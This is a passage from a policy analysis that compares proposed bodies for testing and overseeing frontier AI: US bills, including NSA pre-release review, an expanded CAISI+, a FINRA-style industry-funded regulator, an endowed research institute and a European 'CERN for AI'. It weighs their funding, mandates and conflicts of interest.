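A system like this needs someone to license the auditors, deciding who is competent and removing those who aren't. The US centre is an obvious candidate. Licensing would let a small staff influence many more models than it could test itself. But an auditor who depends on a developer for fees and on the centre for a licence has reasons to please both, and the centre would have to repeat some audits to find out whose interests the auditor had put first. Licensing would also make the centre a kind of regulator, which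 H.R. 9363 rules out. Companies that now share models with NIST because it has no such powers might become more cautious about sharing them.

Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

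### Mandatory review by an intelligence agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the main testing job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government secrets. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with details of training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. The bill is with two committees, and neither is reported to have acted on it.

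This bill is the only current US bill that would make developers give a government body access to a model before release. The NSA also has cleared staff and secure computers, which the centre would need years to acquire. But responsibility would be split, because the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

The NSA's older mission of collecting intelligence is a bigger worry, because it relies partly on exploiting software flaws. When a model finds a serious flaw, the agency may have a reason to keep it secret instead of getting it fixed, a conflict of interest that a civilian tester does not have.

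Another problem is that the developer can release the model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that models can go out without a full review just because the agency is short of staff. Suppose the agency has one team that reviews one model at a time, each review takes 30 days, and three developers submit models on the same day. The team would finish the third review on day 90, a month after the longest possible deadline.

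A narrower bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and have no enforcement powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Because CISA helps defend federal networks, the board would sometimes have to examine CISA's own failures. Congress set up a similar arrangement in 1967, when it put the transport safety board inside the department that ran air traffic control.

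### A much larger centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from mid-2025, proposes an expanded US centre called CAISI+. The centre would stay in the Commerce Department and have three parts, for testing models, responding to emergencies and researching AI safety. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Together, these costs would total $490 million to $1.05 billion over five years. The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 is less than a third of the lowest running cost, while Obernolte's preferred $100 million falls within the range of running costs.

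The money would fund 80 to 150 technical staff, at a running cost of roughly $0.8 million to $1 million each. This covers computers, security, lawyers and managers as well as salaries. The estimate is plausible because UK AISI's yearly budget is no more than about $0.8 million for each of its technical staff.

Most of the set-up money would pay for a secure place to run models. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who steals these can run the model. The memo therefore proposes a computing cluster that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by foreign governments. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one company's training cluster. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's computers.

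CAISI+ would have far more access to top officials than the present centre. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. These powers would make the director hard to ignore, but it's hard to imagine a president giving them to someone several levels down in the Commerce Department whom he didn't know and trust. The White House would want closer control over who held the job as its authority increased.

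The emergency role could also take staff time away from the other roles. In a crisis the president's questions will come first, and the experts who answer them would probably be the same ones who run the tests. Separate directorates help only if each has enough staff of its own.

The memo recommends a five-year authorisation, a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line, and a GAO review after three years. The timing of the review is sensible because Congress would have the results two years before it had to decide on renewal. The memo is more cautious about powers, and recommends that the White House study whether the centre needs legal rights to obtain models or demand documents.

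The proposal's weakest part is the secure facility. By the memo's own account, no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, and reaching the required level will take new research. If that research fails, the centre couldn't safely hold model weights, and much of the set-up spending would be hard to justify. The memo also set a target of full capacity by early 2027, which the centre can't have come close to meeting on $10 million to $15 million a year.

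### A regulator that the industry pays for

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under his proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, every frontier model would have to go through it before release in the US.

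Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. By December there was still no such body. Making participation compulsory would probably require a law.

The design addresses two of the three faults well. The body would have a dedicated mandate, and its income wouldn't depend on Congress passing a budget. It could also pay salaries that the civil service can't. Thirty days is enough for at least some useful tests, since UK AISI and the US centre have both assessed models in less time.

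Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom previously worked on AI at the NSA and NIST, accept the basic form but think its success depends on details the plan leaves open. They compare industry funding to the way banks and companies paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against this conflict of interest by giving public members more board seats than industry, but public members can have conflicts too.

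A body with few funders also depends more on each of them. FINRA's income comes from thousands of firms, and a broker who refuses to join can't do business with the public. If five AI companies shared the cost of a new body equally, each would supply 20% of its budget. During the voluntary stage, any of them could leave and withdraw both its funding and access to its models. The body would therefore be weakest when it was setting its first standards. Drug companies had more opportunity for influence in the talks over renewing the FDA's drug-fee law than in individual reviews, and the same would probably be true of companies funding an AI body.

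Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work to limit that influence. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, but independent organisations would run the tests. For example, the RAND Corporation, which researches national security, could run them with a civil-rights group. Companies would also commit to several years of funding and access to their models in a single agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other. That access would include models used only inside a company, which existing arrangements often miss.

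A frontier AI body needs its own secrecy rules because, unlike most brokers' accounts, a report on how a model attacks power grids is a national security matter. A body that held such reports for every developer would be a valuable target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for cleared officials. They warn that without agreed limits, officials tend to classify more and more. The halt to the US centre's reports in June makes this fear reasonable.

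Nguyen and colleagues' reply fixes the conflict of interest but creates new coordination problems. The standards, tools and tests would belong to different organisations with different funders, and allied governments and public interest groups would also have seats. The reply doesn't settle who would decide if testers disagreed about whether a model was safe, or say who would provide the neutral money. If it came from Congress, the most sensitive part of the system would again depend on yearly appropriations.

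### An endowed institute

The economist Scott Wallsten thinks governments are designing AI institutions before they understand the problem. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, he says "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings. He proposes a private research institute with about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year. It would study how companies and governments compete, whether companies' safety policies change what they do, and which international agreements are verifiable. It wouldn't test models or need access to them, so developers couldn't punish it by withholding access.

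Under Wallsten's proposal, AI companies and foundations would give the institute a $250 million endowment that they could never take back. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. The institute would be located well away from Washington and Brussels to keep its scholars out of daily politics. Wallsten's main precedent is the Santa Fe Institute, a private centre for the study of complex systems that has lasted four decades.

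Spending $12 million a year would draw 4.8% of the endowment. If investments earned 5% a year after inflation, the money would last indefinitely; at 3%, it would run out in about 33 years. Both periods are far longer than any government has promised to fund a frontier AI body.

Wallsten overstates how fragile the alternatives are. He describes the US AI Safety Institute as "dismantled" and treats the UK institute's renaming as a similar fate, but both kept testing frontier models. His own evidence also shows that private money doesn't guarantee survival. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford relied mostly on donations, and the university closed it in 2024.

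The hopes for the institute are based on RAND's work in the 1950s, when its researchers developed many of the ideas behind nuclear deterrence, such as the need for forces that could survive a first strike. Wallsten acknowledges that RAND also made serious errors, notably over Vietnam, and that others might have had the same ideas without it. He argues that AI scholars don't need model weights, just as RAND's strategists didn't need enriched uranium to think about nuclear war. This is only partly convincing, because RAND worked closely with the Air Force and its most influential study of bomber bases used classified information. Scholars who know only what companies choose to publish could base their theories on wrong assumptions.

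A section called "Why This Might Be Wrong" sets out several further objections:

- Rules on AI development may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and an institute that assumes the need for rules could make this worse.
- AI may be so entangled with ordinary computing that nobody could govern one without governing the other.
- Existing models, such as aviation safety or arms control, may work well enough with some changes.
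- Several overlapping bodies may do better than one.
- AI may not be a single, well-defined problem at all. The internet developed through technical standards, competition and piecemeal laws, without a grand strategy.

Wallsten replies that most of these objections raise questions the institute would study. He adds that an unnecessary institute would waste $12 million a year, while lacking one that was needed could cost far more. Without some estimate of the chance of success, this argument would justify almost any cheap project. Ten years would cost $120 million, so with a one in twenty chance of producing something useful, the result would have to be worth $2.4 billion to break even. Ideas that helped prevent a disaster could be worth that much, but it isn't obvious.

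The more practical objection is that nobody would have to read the institute's work. Wallsten thinks the founders' design should be revised or abandoned if the institute hasn't informed at least one real decision within five years. But the donors couldn't take their money back, so the trustees would probably have to judge their own institute and decide whether to close it.

### A public developer for Europe

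CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that none would build alone. "CERN for AI" has become a popular name for very different plans. Wallsten cites a survey that found fourteen of them, from shared computers to international safety testing. The most detailed is Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues' *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed body would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years.

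In-house teams would work on the most sensitive projects. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside researchers, as DARPA's do in the US. The founding members would be EU and neighbouring countries, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Most of the money would come from the EU, member governments and companies, with some from licences and renting out computers.

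A board of member countries would make the laboratory's final decisions. Two boards of independent experts would publish their views, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on whether to scale up and release its systems. The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, which the EU uses for research partnerships with governments and companies. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that this form combines public accountability with some of the flexibility of a start-up.

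The expert boards are a serious attempt to avoid the problem of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. But the boards would only advise, and a board that recommended against releasing the first successful model would face strong pressure after members had spent €30 billion. The EU AI Office would also have to enforce the AI Act against a developer that the EU partly owned.

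The analogy with CERN has other weaknesses. Unlike particle physics, frontier AI has rich commercial competitors and produces some results that are too dangerous to publish. Wallsten adds that large shared facilities tend to cause arguments over where to build them, who pays and who is in charge. The AI laboratory would also need at least €10 billion, while CERN runs on well under €2 billion a year.

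Even that might not be enough, because the whole three-year budget is only about half of what Meta spent on capital projects in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues answered this kind of objection by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with relatively few resources. The richest developer doesn't always win, but DeepSeek was a small company that could change direction quickly. A laboratory with a dozen or more governments on its board would find that harder.

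European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a CERN for AI, but no such laboratory exists. The Commission's plan to put €20 billion towards large computing centres would pay for some of the equipment but would not create the institution. The EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027, so a project this large would most naturally begin with the next one. New EU programmes can start late, as happened in the last budget cycle.

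### Trade-offs that no design avoids

| Design | Split responsibility | Short-term money | Older or conflicting mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The director joins White House discussions but can't demand an answer | Yearly votes continue | The centre stays in NIST, and a study of moving it is optional |
| CAISI+ | The director reports directly to the president in emergencies | Multi-year appropriation, if Congress agrees | Emergencies could displace testing and research |
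| NSA review | Commerce writes the rules and the NSA tests | Yearly votes, but a large host | Intelligence gathering could conflict with fixing flaws |
| FINRA-style body | One body in the original plan, several in the critics' version | Fees replace yearly votes | Dedicated, but dependent on developers |
| Endowed institute | Has no formal role to share | Endowment | Dedicated |
| CERN for AI | One laboratory under many governments | Large initial commitment | Builds AI and judges its safety |

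The endowed institute comes out best in this table because it attempts the least. It has no formal role in any decision, so it can't clash with other agencies or delay a release. At the other extreme, the director of CAISI+ could put a warning in front of the president within hours. That would give the director great influence, but would make it hard to contradict the president in public. A right to a written answer, like the transport safety board's, would give a body some influence without requiring it to be close to those in power, but none of the plans for the US centre includes one.

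Permanence has a drawback in this field, because definitions go out of date within a year or two. H.R. 9363 deals with this partly through its expiry date, but that puts the whole centre at risk every time the law needs renewing. A less disruptive provision would let the centre itself define which AI systems the law covers and update the definition without a vote in Congress. CAISI+ would make its core functions permanent after a trial period, while Congress periodically reviewed particular programmes. Nguyen and colleagues would write a duty to revise testing methods into the new body's charter. The risk in all these arrangements is that whoever controls the definition can narrow it to exclude an inconvenient model from the law.

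Secure funding is harder to stop when a body does badly. If Congress gives the US centre $100 million for a year and it does badly, legislators can stop after losing that sum. Donors who give Wallsten's institute $250 million can't stop its funding afterwards. Their money is private, so taxpayers lose less if the institute fails, but the public also has less say in what it studies. Governments funding a CERN-style laboratory could refuse to pay for a fourth year, but by then they would have spent €30 billion on buildings, chips and staff, and few ministers would want to announce that it had been wasted.
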